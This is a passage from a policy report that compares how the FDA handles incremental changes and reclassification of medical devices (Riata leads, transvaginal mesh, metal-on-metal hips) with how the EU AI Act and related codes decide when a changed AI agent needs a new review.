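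Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues counted 10,776 supplements to 373 devices that the FDA first approved between 2008 and 2019 (*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, 2023).

| Type of supplement | Typical change | Number | Clinical data required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel-track | New uses and some major design changes | 132 (1.2%) | Yes |
| 180-day | Major design changes, new labelling | 1,801 (16.7%) | No |
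| Real-time | Minor design changes | 1,239 (11.5%) | No |
| Special | Labelling that improves safety | 354 (3.3%) | No |
| 30-day notice | Manufacturing changes | 7,250 (67.3%) | No |

Most supplements therefore concern how a company makes the device rather than what the device does. Of the 1,635 supplements that changed a design or component, 61% went through the real-time route, which is for minor changes.

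*FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) covers a longer period, 1979 to 2012, for pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and similar devices. The FDA approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements in that time, with a median of 50 supplements per original. Of all supplements, 37% changed the device's design. The approvals stayed active for a median of 15 years.

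Of 64 supplements for larger changes reviewed through the 180-day route between 2010 and 2012, only 15 (23%) included new clinical data. According to Healio (2014), Rome and colleagues warned that minor changes may add up to a substantially different device. Their figures show how often companies changed these devices, but not how much any device differed from its original design.

The supplement route lets patients benefit from new technology sooner, Rome says in Harvard Medical School's *New study by HMS student evaluates FDA approval of cardiac devices*. If every improved battery needed a full clinical trial, some patients would receive an older pacemaker while a better one awaited approval.

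### The Riata lead

A lead is an insulated wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. St. Jude Medical applied to sell its Riata Series 1500 leads on 31 January 2002, and the FDA approved them 39 days later, according to the approval record *P950022 S014*. St. Jude applied through a real-time supplement to a premarket approval (PMA) from the mid-1990s, although the record describes the products as "new defibrillation lead systems". *P950022 S010* shows that in 2000 the same PMA had covered a lead system sold under another name, Ventritex.

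In some Riata leads, the inner wires wore through the silicone insulation. St. Jude finished withdrawing the silicone leads from sale in December 2010 and warned doctors in November 2011, when about 79,000 remained in the United States, according to a company presentation by Mark Carlson. The presentation dates the leads' approval to June 2001, so the 2002 supplement may not have been the first for a Riata product.

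The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Riata ST Silicone Insulated Leads* (2012) lists the cause as "Device Design" for the 128,000 leads in the Riata ST group. About 227,000 patients worldwide had received one of the recalled Riata models, according to *Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance*.

Riata is a better example of a new design approved as a minor change than of many small changes adding up. Judging by its number, it was the fourteenth supplement to its PMA, but at least one of the earlier supplements only added a factory and a sterilisation site.

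It is also uncertain whether a clinical trial would have caught the problem. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* cites a study of 4,358 Riata leads in which 5.2% of the thicker type and 3.3% of the thinner type had failed electrically after a median of five years. It describes such rates as similar to those of earlier leads and notes that a lead with exposed wires may still work. At a failure rate of about 1% a year, a one-year trial with 300 patients would have had around three failures, too few to distinguish Riata from an ordinary lead. Follow-up after approval would have been more likely to reveal the problem, and Rome and colleagues recommend more of it.

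### Supplements and recalls

Dubin and colleagues tested whether devices with more supplements had more recalls. Companies recalled 97 of the 373 devices (26%). Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of any recall (95% confidence interval 15% to 44%) and a 32% higher risk of the most serious kind of recall (6% to 64%).

The study can't show that the changes caused the recalls. The maker of a widely used device has more reasons to change it and more chances to discover a fault. A company with a faulty device may also file supplements to fix it. Since two thirds of the supplements concerned manufacturing, their number is a poor measure of how much a device's design had changed.

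The median time from approval to first recall was also only 1.9 years, when a typical device would have had about five supplements. This is some evidence against the idea that recalls come from decades of small changes, but the study stopped at the end of 2021, so it missed later recalls.

Individual cases can be more suggestive. In 2010, the FDA approved a change to the bend relief, a part of an implanted heart pump called the HeartMate II. In 2012, the pump was recalled because bend reliefs were coming loose. But Dubin and colleagues could not confirm a connection, because the FDA's database doesn't record whether the redesign caused the fault.

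### What a PCCP contains

Adding up changes and filing supplements both involve a decision at each change. With a PCCP such as UpDoc's, the company and the FDA make much of that decision beforehand. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows such plans for both PMA and 510(k) devices.

The U.S. Code sets two conditions for a plan to change a 510(k) device. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak product cleared by promising to improve it. The device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. The FDA may set performance requirements and require the company to give notice if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

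The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025. It recommends that a plan have three parts. For software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, they might be:

- a description of the changes, such as retraining the software on images from new cameras;
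- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the test images and the minimum accuracy;
- an assessment of their impact, including the risk that the software gets better with new cameras but worse with old ones.

Some changes don't belong in a plan. An FDA official quoted in RAPS's *FDA official discusses use cases* said that companies sometimes "shoot for the moon" and try to include a new intended use. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, summarising a 2024 draft for devices in general, lists changes that need new clinical data or add a new group of patients as unsuitable. RAPS's *Figuring out the limits of predetermined change* says that moving from prescription to over-the-counter sale may also be unsuitable, because it can bring new risks. If a change falls outside the plan or fails its tests, the company needs a new submission, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance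 On AI For Medical Devices* (2025).

Outsiders can learn something about a plan from the device's public summary. King & Spalding's *FDA publishes final predetermined change control plan guidance* reports that, under the 2024 version of the guidance, summaries should describe the planned changes, the test methods and the criteria for passing. But UpDoc's summary left out the possible change to the maximum insulin dose. Outsiders will find it harder to learn how much companies use their plans, because companies don't have to file a submission for each change.

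### Whether a plan restrains drift

A PCCP limits drift in one way that ordinary clearance doesn't, because section 515C allows only the version that the FDA reviewed to serve as a predicate. If the retina software goes through eight planned updates, a competitor must still compare its product with the original. An updated version could presumably become a predicate if its maker obtained a new clearance, but the FDA would then have reviewed it.

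A plan also requires a company to state its limits before it has an interest in a particular update. A team that has spent six months on a new version has a strong reason to decide that a small loss of accuracy doesn't matter. That is harder to do if the company and the FDA have already agreed on the lowest acceptable score.

On the other hand, a plan removes reviews of changes large enough to need them. The reviewer has to judge those changes before anyone has built them, and approving a long list is harder than approving one finished update. The company can also still make smaller changes outside the plan by recording its reasons.

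A plan can restrain or permit drift, depending largely on how it defines its limits. Suppose the retina software detects 90% of cases when the FDA clears it. If the plan lets each new version detect one percentage point less than the version before, eight updates could lower the figure to 82%. If the plan instead requires every version to detect at least 90% on the same set of test images, the eighth update must meet the same standard as the first. Even then, the company must avoid training the software on the test images, or the score will no longer reliably measure how well the software detects new cases.

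### Retraining without removing the clinician

Suppose the plan for the retina software allows retraining every three months. Each new version must detect the disease in at least 90% of people who have it and correctly rule it out in at least 85% of people who don't. A clinician approves every result before the patient receives it, and the plan doesn't allow the company to remove that step.

| Change | What the company must do |
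|---|---|
| A retrained version detects 91% of cases and correctly clears 87% of healthy people | Release it under the plan and record the results |
| A retrained version detects 93% but correctly clears only 83% | Retrain it again or file a new 510(k) |
| The software sends results without a clinician's approval | File a new 510(k), because the change removes a safeguard |
| Clinicians start approving results without looking at the photographs | Nothing under the plan, because the software hasn't changed |

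The accuracy limits cannot replace the rule about approval. Suppose 10,000 people use the software each year and 1,000 of them have the disease. The first retrained version would miss 90 cases and wrongly flag 1,170 healthy people, making 1,260 errors. If clinicians catch half of these, 630 reach patients. Removing the clinicians would double that number without changing the software's accuracy.

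The plan would stop the company from removing the approval step, but it wouldn't stop clinicians from relying on the software more. If they eventually caught only one error in ten, 1,134 errors would reach patients each year. Every version could still pass its tests, and the company might have nothing to report, because the software would be working as intended.

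## Moving a device to another risk class

A new 510(k), a PMA supplement or a PCCP deals with one company's device. Reclassification is a regulator's decision to move a whole type of device to a higher or lower risk class. A tiered regime relies on it when products have become too risky for their class or have turned out safer than people feared.

### How the FDA reclassifies a device

The FDA can start a reclassification itself, or an interested person can petition for one. Either way, the agency needs "new information". According to the FDA's *Obstetrical and Gynecological Devices; Reclassification of Surgical Mesh* (2016), this can include reevaluating old data after medical science has advanced or the agency has gained new powers. The information must be valid scientific evidence and must be public, so the FDA can't rely on trade secrets or on the contents of a PMA application it is still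 reviewing.

The FDA must publish a proposal, convene an expert panel and consider public comments before it issues a final order. For a move up to class III, the proposal has to explain why class II controls are not enough. Until July 2012 the agency had to write a formal regulation each time, but Congress replaced this with an administrative order. The process is still slow, and for transvaginal mesh the FDA took 20 months to go from proposal to final order.

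A move to class III takes two orders, one to change the class and one to require PMA applications. Companies can keep selling existing products until 90 days after the second order or 30 months after the classification becomes final, whichever is later. A company that applies by then can go on selling while the FDA reviews its application, as the FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) explains for hip implants. It must stop if the FDA refuses approval.

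Neither order affects implants that patients already have. The FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh Implants* advises women who received mesh for prolapse and have no symptoms to continue their routine check-ups.

The FDA needs less evidence to move a device to class III than to ban it. A ban generally requires an "unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury", and a mandatory recall requires a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. An implant can go into class III if it presents a potential unreasonable risk and nobody has enough information to control that risk. In 2011 Public Citizen petitioned for a ban on transvaginal mesh for prolapse, and the FDA refused in 2014, according to Public Citizen's *Banning sales of surgical mesh*. The agency chose to reclassify the mesh because it considered the mesh's safety unproven, which is a weaker claim than saying the mesh was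 dangerous.

A stricter class can also make it harder for patients to sue. In 1996 the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over the design of a 510(k) device, but in 2008 it blocked such claims over a device with a PMA, because the FDA had required the company to make the device almost exactly as approved. During the hip proceedings, someone asked the FDA to confirm that patients with older implants could still sue. The agency declined to give a general answer.

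### Transvaginal mesh

Pelvic organ prolapse occurs when weakened tissue lets the bladder, uterus or rectum bulge into the vagina. Surgeons can repair it with the patient's own tissue or reinforce the repair with mesh, which they insert through the abdomen or the vagina. Only mesh inserted through the vagina moved to class III.

According to the FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011), gynaecologists in the 1990s cut hernia mesh to shape and used it for transvaginal repairs. Companies later developed mesh for these repairs, then sold it in kits with insertion tools. The FDA typically cleared these products based on laboratory and animal tests, without clinical data.

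| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1992 | The FDA starts clearing mesh labelled for prolapse repair, in class II |
| 2002 | It clears the first mesh made specifically for prolapse |
| October 2008 | It issues its first public warning |
| July 2011 | It warns that serious complications are not rare |
| September 2011 | An expert panel recommends class III |
| January 2012 | The FDA starts ordering companies to study their products |
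| April 2014 | It proposes class III |
| January 2016 | It moves the mesh to class III |
| July 2018 | The deadline for PMA applications passes |
| April 2019 | The FDA rejects the last three products and orders the companies to stop selling them |

The 1992 date comes from the FDA's *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2014), which reports more than 100 clearances for prolapse by 2014. The earliest were probably for general meshes whose labels listed prolapse among other uses. The first warning came 16 years after the first clearance and six years after the first purpose-made product. The FDA changed the class seven years and two months after the warning, and sales ended ten and a half years after it.

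In 2010 alone, about 300,000 American women had prolapse surgery. Industry estimates suggest that a third of these operations used mesh, and that surgeons inserted it through the vagina in three quarters of those cases, or about 75,000 women.

Reports of injuries first drew the FDA's attention. It received 1,503 reports about mesh for prolapse between 2008 and 2010, more than five times as many as in the previous three years. The FDA acknowledged that publicity, wider use or more products could explain some of the increase.

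Published studies provided firmer evidence. A review of 110 studies covering 11,785 women found that in about 10% of them the mesh came through the vaginal wall within a year. Among the affected women with non-absorbable synthetic mesh, 56% needed surgery to remove some of it, and a few needed two or three operations. Randomised trials had not shown that women felt better after a repair with mesh than after one without it, although mesh did seem to support the front wall of the vagina better. The FDA based its case for class III on the well-documented harm and the lack of an established benefit.

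The warnings had some effect before the law changed. Surgeons used mesh in 30% of prolapse procedures in 2011 and 23% in 2013, according to a study reported by RAPS (2016). The researchers thought the 2011 warning's stronger wording partly explained why it had more effect than the first.

### A different baseline for mesh

Reclassification also meant that companies had to compare their mesh with surgery done without mesh. Previously they had compared it with an earlier mesh, as in the predicate chains that Zargar and Carr traced. In February 2019 an expert panel advised that mesh should be more effective after 36 months than surgery without it, and about as safe. The three remaining products did not meet that standard.

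The companies had to keep following the women already in their studies. According to the FDA, the final results, in 2021 and 2022, showed that surgery with mesh and surgery without it were similarly effective and safe at 36 months. The agency still judged mesh's balance of benefits and risks unfavourable, because mesh can erode through tissue and stitches alone don't carry that risk.

This was arguably too strict, because in 2016 the FDA had seen a possible benefit for carefully chosen women with severe or recurrent prolapse, and those women lost an option. But a permanent implant that is hard to remove should probably have to offer some advantage over surgery without it. The FDA could have asked for that comparison in the 1990s, before tens of thousands of women a year were receiving the product.

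The change also applied only to mesh for transvaginal repair of prolapse. About 50 public comments asked the FDA to reclassify mesh for other uses, such as hernias and urinary incontinence, but its proposal had not covered them. The panel had recommended leaving incontinence mesh in class II because the evidence for the most common type was better.

### Metal-on-metal hips

Metal-on-metal hips were already in class III, so the FDA didn't have to reclassify them, only call for PMA applications. Until it called for them, companies could use the 510(k) route because the type had been on sale before 1976.

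The FDA had identified the problem long before the ASR recall. In 1994 it put these hips on a list of 15 high-priority device types that it believed "presented an unreasonably high risk to public health". It planned to propose PMA requirements for all 15 by 1996. In 2001 an expert panel recommended keeping the hips in class III because there was too little information to write special controls for class II. In 2002 the FDA rejected a petition to move them to a lower class, and in 2005 it received another.

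Between late 2002 and late 2007, the FDA cleared 20 submissions for metal-on-metal hips. It cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip in July 2008, and DePuy recalled it about two years later. The FDA ordered manufacturers to study their implants in May 2011, proposed to require premarket approval in January 2013 and issued the final order in February 2016. Companies had until 18 May 2016 to apply.

The binding change came roughly five and a half years after the recall, but nearly 22 years after the FDA put the hips on its high-priority list. If the agency had kept to its 1994 plan and left the hips in class III, the ASR XL would probably have needed a PMA before any American patient received the implant.

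Missing evidence probably does not explain this delay. In its final order, the FDA relied on the 2001 panel meeting to satisfy the legal requirement for one, almost 15 years after it took place. It also cited recalls and injury reports. But its main argument, that nobody knew enough about these hips to regulate them as class II devices, had been available all along.

### High-risk devices that used the 510(k)

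The hips were part of a much larger backlog. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to decide by December 1995 whether each remaining high-risk device type from before 1976 should move to a lower class or stay in class III. The types that stayed would need PMAs. In *Medical Devices* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FDA had cleared 228 submissions for class III devices through the 510(k) process in five years. The submissions covered 24 device types, 20 of which could still use that process in October 2008.

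In its database, the FDA listed 66% of the 228 devices as implantable, life-sustaining or of significant risk, compared with 25% of the class II devices it cleared.

GAO also followed up the 117 types in the FDA's 1994 plan.

| Group in the 1994 plan | Types | Moved to a lower class | Now need a PMA | Could still use a 510(k) in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Other types not expected to move down | 27 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
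| Likely to move down | 31 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| Little used | 44 | 4 | 39 | 1 |
| Total | 117 | 45 | 53 | 19 |

The totals make the FDA look stricter than it was. Of the 53 device types that came to need a PMA, 39 were hardly used any more. Among the 73 types in wider use, the agency moved 41 to a lower class and required PMAs for 14.

One reason for the delay was cost. In 2005 the FDA spent an average of about $870,000 reviewing each PMA application and $18,200 reviewing each 510(k). Officials told GAO that they would deal with the remaining types as resources and priorities allowed, but gave no dates. The FDA also reversed some decisions. In 1995 it required PMAs for devices that stimulate the brain with a weak electric current, but it withdrew the requirement in 1997.

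Automated external defibrillators were in the backlog too. These portable devices analyse a person's heart rhythm and deliver a shock if it could restore a normal beat. The FDA used to regulate them together with monitors that detect an abnormal rhythm and sound an alarm. In 2003 it moved the monitors to class II and left the defibrillators in class III, which in effect separated devices that warn from devices that treat. But the FDA still accepted 510(k) submissions for defibrillators. It cleared 30 in the five years that GAO studied, and didn't require PMAs until 2015.

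After GAO's report, the FDA began working through the 26 remaining device types. It aimed to finish by the second quarter of 2015 but finished in December 2019, according to GAO. That was almost 11 years after the report and 24 years after the deadline Congress had set.

### Moves to a lower class

Downward moves are normal, because the law puts new types of device in class III whatever their risk. As doctors gain experience with a device, the FDA may learn enough to write special controls for it. A company can then release an improved version without repeating a full PMA, and patients may get it sooner and more cheaply. Even on the 1994 high-priority list, five of the 15 types eventually moved down.

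The FDA has also used the 510(k) as a substitute for reclassification. The Institute of Medicine explains that after 1976 the agency would have had to either process ever more PMAs or reclassify new devices through a slow and laborious procedure. Instead, the FDA chose to read "substantial equivalence" broadly, so that companies could link most new devices to older ones in a lower class. Some of the drift in predicate chains therefore began as a way to avoid reclassification.

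Automated insulin dosing moved from class III to class II through a De Novo request. In 2016 the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, a pump system that adjusts a patient's background insulin automatically, through a PMA. In December 2019 it granted a De Novo request for Tandem's Control-IQ, software that adjusts background insulin and also gives correction doses automatically, which created a new class II device type. Control-IQ thus entered a lower class than the 670G despite having more control over insulin. This is reasonable if the special controls are good enough, but it means a lower class doesn't imply less authority.

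The FDA has also moved some image-analysis software to a lower risk class. In 1998 it approved, as a class III device, a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In January 2020 it moved this kind of software to class II, along with programs that mark possible lung nodules and tooth decay. The new classification covers software that draws a clinician's attention to part of an image but doesn't replace the clinician's own reading. If radiologists began to look only at the marked areas, the classification wouldn't cover that use, even though the software hadn't changed.

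The FDA is still moving devices to lower risk classes. In November 2025 it proposed class II for a group of genetic tests that help doctors match cancer patients with particular drugs. Most of these tests had needed premarket approval because a wrong result can lead to the wrong treatment. The FDA argues that it has now reviewed enough of them to know which controls they need.

Regulators sometimes move low-risk products to a higher class. In January 2017 the FDA moved the surgical instruments used with urogynaecological mesh up from class I (*Obstetrical and Gynecological Devices; Reclassification of Surgical Instrumentation*, 2017). Most were ordinary-looking needles with plastic handles.

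### Whether correction depends on injuries

On a favourable reading, reclassification works but is late. Transvaginal mesh left the market, and the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips and eventually cleared its backlog. A harsher reading is that devices move to a higher risk class only after patients have been visibly hurt.

The law doesn't require injuries before a device is moved to class III, since a lack of information can be enough. The FDA lacked clinical data on most prolapse mesh from the start, and its panel noted in 2001 that information about hip implants was lacking. Yet the FDA proposed stricter rules for each only after injury reports had accumulated. On timing alone, the harsher reading fits both cases better.

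People study mesh and hip implants because patients were injured, so these cases were always likely to suggest that moves to a higher risk class depend on injuries. GAO's 117 device types are a fairer sample. The 39 little-used types show that the FDA could tighten the rules without a scandal, though few companies had a reason to resist. The 14 types in wider use would be a better test, but GAO doesn't explain what prompted each decision. The record is strong evidence that upward moves come late, but only limited evidence that they depend on injuries.

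Injuries may also matter more because they move a device up the agency's queue than because they provide evidence of its risk. An agency with a long backlog and too few reviewers will naturally start with the device in the news. If so, more staff or binding deadlines would help, although the FDA missed the deadline that Congress set for 1995.

### Evidence that a software agent might not leave

An implant leaves evidence that an AI agent might not. The comparison below is an inference from how the two products work, since no regulator has yet reclassified a type of agent this way.

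A surgeon who sees mesh coming through the vaginal wall knows which product to report, because only mesh can cause that injury. But suppose the shop's refunds agent gets a new permission, and wrongful refusals rise from 40 to 50 per 1,000 customers. None of the 50 can tell whether the new permission caused their refusal, and most will assume the shop simply said no. Someone would have to compare the rates before and after the change to see the increase.

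Implant patients are also easier to find. Hospitals record which model each patient received, and those records helped joint registries spot the ASR's early failures. The people affected by an agent may be customers or job applicants who never knew that an agent had handled their case. The agent may also have changed several times since then, while a patient's hip implant stays the same model.

Researchers could compare mesh with surgery without mesh because surgeons still performed both. A company that replaces its refunds staff with an agent may soon have no staff left to compare it with. It could reserve a random sample of cases for human staff, but it would have to plan this before the staff left.

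A company can withdraw an agent's permission in minutes, while women with eroding mesh sometimes needed several operations to have it removed. An agent's logs could also record every action, which no implant registry does. But those logs usually belong to the company that runs the agent, and a regulator bound by the FDA's rule could not base a reclassification on logs that the company kept confidential as trade secrets.

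A regulator would also have to specify which agents it was moving. The FDA could limit its order to mesh used for one condition and inserted by one route. But an order covering "customer service agents" would include both an agent that looks up purchases and one that can pay out €728 without asking anyone.

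## What triggers a new review under AI laws and company policies

Reclassification applies to a whole type of product at once, but a change to one company's AI agent leads to a new review only if it meets the trigger in a law or policy that covers the agent. Triggers can be compared by what event sets them off, what baseline the change is measured against, who judges the change, and whether the agent's authority counts.

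### Classification by intended purpose

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is when the system's intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education and access to essential services such as credit.

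The provider decides whether its own system is high-risk, and national authorities can overrule that decision. The provider also has a lot of influence over the system's intended purpose, because the Act defines it by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are nonbinding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

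Under this reading, an agent sold as "an assistant for any office task" may be high-risk before its authority starts to grow. A customer service agent probably isn't high-risk if the company selling it clearly rules out credit decisions, however large the refunds the agent can pay.

The provider classifies a system by comparing its purpose with a list, not with an earlier version. A series of small changes therefore can't hide a new purpose from anyone who checks the list. But if the system gains authority while its purpose stays the same, its classification doesn't change.

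Under Article 6(3), a system used in an Annex III area is exempt from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, and if it doesn't profile people. Whether a system qualifies can depend on how people use it. Suppose a tool gathers job applicants' certificates into folders for a recruiter. If the recruiter starts rejecting everyone with an incomplete folder without looking further, the tool is in effect deciding who gets rejected, although its documentation still describes preparatory work.

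### Substantial modification

Once a high-risk system is on the market, the main trigger for a new review is a substantial modification. Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this assessment itself, so a new review may not involve anyone outside the company.

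CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series.

| Change to the recruitment system | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Probably, unless the first assessment covered this |
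| The retailer uses it for all its jobs, not just entry-level ones | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Unclear, since results may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Unclear, since the risks may change although the code doesn't |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |

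Despite this uncertainty, the Act has the advantage of a fixed baseline: changes are compared with the version the provider assessed, as under the FDA's rule for cleared devices. But it also relies on the company to add up its own changes.

CERRE suggests a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification. It presents the check as an optional backstop and says the Commission should weigh the benefits against the extra work for companies. It generally advises that routine updates should not trigger a new assessment, so that providers don't delay improvements to avoid one.

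Changes to an agent's authority count indirectly, because the high-risk requirements include human oversight and risk management. Removing an approval step could therefore affect compliance. CERRE's list of changes that may matter includes new tools, weaker safeguards and different arrangements for human oversight. CERRE also recommends learning from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, which has a similar definition of substantial modification. The test in that guidance is whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible. By that test, letting a refunds agent read incoming email would probably matter more than raising its refund limit by 25%.

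Changes can also escape review when several systems work together. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate how risky an operation will be for each patient. A second system uses that score when suggesting anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it when setting the threshold for alarms after surgery. The first system's maker recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems may now receive scores outside the range their makers tested, even though nobody has modified them.

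### Changes planned in advance

For high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes from a new review if the provider specified them at the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The FDA's predetermined change control plans are similar, but the FDA approves those plans, while a provider that assesses its own system also approves its own list of changes.

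Providers can therefore choose how much future change their first assessment covers. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, because a broad assessment leaves less to reassess later. Suppose a lending agent can make loans of up to €500. If its provider assesses the risks of loans up to €5,000 and plans for gradual increases, the limit can rise to €5,000 without another assessment. That is reasonable if the provider tested what happens at €5,000, but much less so if it chose that figure as a convenient margin.

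The exemption's scope is also unclear. It mentions systems that continue to learn, but many agents gain authority when someone edits a setting. A provider could still argue that it had foreseen the edit, since the general definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes.

### Behaviour that drifts between releases

Some agents change their behaviour without a new release. For example, an agent might store notes about past cases that affect how it handles new ones. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift and discuss when it goes beyond adaptation the provider anticipated and becomes a substantial modification.

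They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace its drift. A provider that can't establish how the agent's behaviour has changed can't show that the agent still matches the version it assessed. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A later reviewer could also compare the agent with this inventory.

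No court has confirmed this legal argument, and it applies only to high-risk agents, so a customer service agent's behaviour can drift untraceably without breaching these requirements.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 applies when someone other than the original provider makes the change. A deployer or another company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The shop would probably meet the last condition by letting its refunds agent decide which customers may pay in instalments.

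The AI Omnibus rewrote part of this article. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, warn it about known failures and provide access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The shop would then have to assess an agent it didn't build, without much help.

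The original provider may never learn of the change. CERRE finds no direct duty on the modifier to notify the provider, and a provider with thousands of customers can't easily monitor what each one does.

Article 25 works best when someone makes a deliberate decision. In an example from CERRE, a company buys a general assistant for all its staff. HR employees first use it to summarise CVs and later to compare candidates' skills and experience, but they still rank the candidates themselves. It is hard to say when, or whether, the assistant has acquired a recruitment purpose. An agent could also start contributing to a high-risk purpose on its own, as part of a broader task.

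A general assistant like this has no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline, so, as CERRE points out, substantial modification doesn't properly apply to it. CERRE wants the Commission to explain how Article 25 applies to agents.

The European Commission hasn't settled this. It was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 when it published its draft on classification, and Future of Life Institute's *Article 96* shows that the Act also requires it to write guidelines on substantial modification. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission says the existing definitions cover agents but calls its regulatory thinking on them "only preliminary".

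### Start dates and older systems

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This was partly because harmonised standards, which detail how to meet the requirements, weren't ready. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Until more appear, providers will find it harder to judge whether a change affects compliance.

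Article 111(2) applies the high-risk rules to systems already in use before those dates only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

A lender that puts a credit-scoring agent into service in November 2027 could run it for years without a conformity assessment, as long as the lender makes no significant change to the agent's design. Under a recital in the Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the Act defines a substantial modification by comparison with the system's initial conformity assessment, which this agent never had.

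The lender would also have a reason to keep each update small and to describe new permissions as changes to settings rather than design. The arrangement is a little like the treatment of medical devices sold before 1976. It spares companies from reassessing everything at once but leaves the oldest systems with the weakest baseline.

### Modified general-purpose models

The Act doesn't specify what kind of modification to a general-purpose model creates a new model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for companies that modify another company's model, for example by training it further on their own data. A company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

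Few companies will get near the threshold, which is 10^25 operations for a model trained with 3 × 10^25. If a shop trains a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens (short pieces of text) from its customer chats, that takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. This is about one 17,000th of the threshold.

The threshold is easy to apply and gives companies certainty, but it is almost unrelated to a model's authority. Connecting the model to a payment system gives it more authority but uses no training compute. When the original provider updates its own model, the guidelines generally treat the result as the same model at a later stage in its lifecycle, and the provider's duties continue.

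Authority matters more in deciding which models pose systemic risk, a category with extra duties. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that designation. But the designation still concerns what the model can do across its many uses, and raising the refund limit for one shop's agent does not trigger a new assessment.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request documents, evaluate models and issue fines. So far it has mostly talked with companies about compliance, and it expects to use its formal powers when those talks fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

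### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to meet their duties, lets a provider compare a new model with a "safe reference model", which is similar to a predicate. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the provider can do less testing and may skip the outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects.

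The comparison depends mainly on three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks. And the provider must not know of any other difference, such as in safeguards or tool access, that would increase the risk.

As with substantial equivalence, evidence about an earlier product reduces the evidence needed for a later one, and the company chooses the comparison. But long chains are harder to build under the Code. A device cleared through a 510(k) can immediately become a predicate, whereas a reference model must generally have gone through the full risk assessment itself, not just qualified by comparison with another model.

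As an exception, models that were on the market before the Code came out can serve as references without a full assessment under it, much as devices from before 1976 could serve as predicates. The provider must still have enough information about such a model and no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The Code also deals better than the FDA with a reference that turns out to be unsafe. If a model loses its status as a safe reference, providers that relied on it have six months to find another or apply the full process. The FDA has no such procedure for devices whose predicate is later recalled.

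The comparison mostly concerns the model, as do the benchmarks it relies on. An agent could gain access to a company's bank account while running on a model correctly judged "similarly safe or safer" compared with the last one.

### US banks

Guidance issued in 2011, known as SR 11-7, called for US banks to revalidate their models after material changes and to review each one at least once a year. On 17 April 2026, three federal banking regulators replaced it with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI, according to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026).

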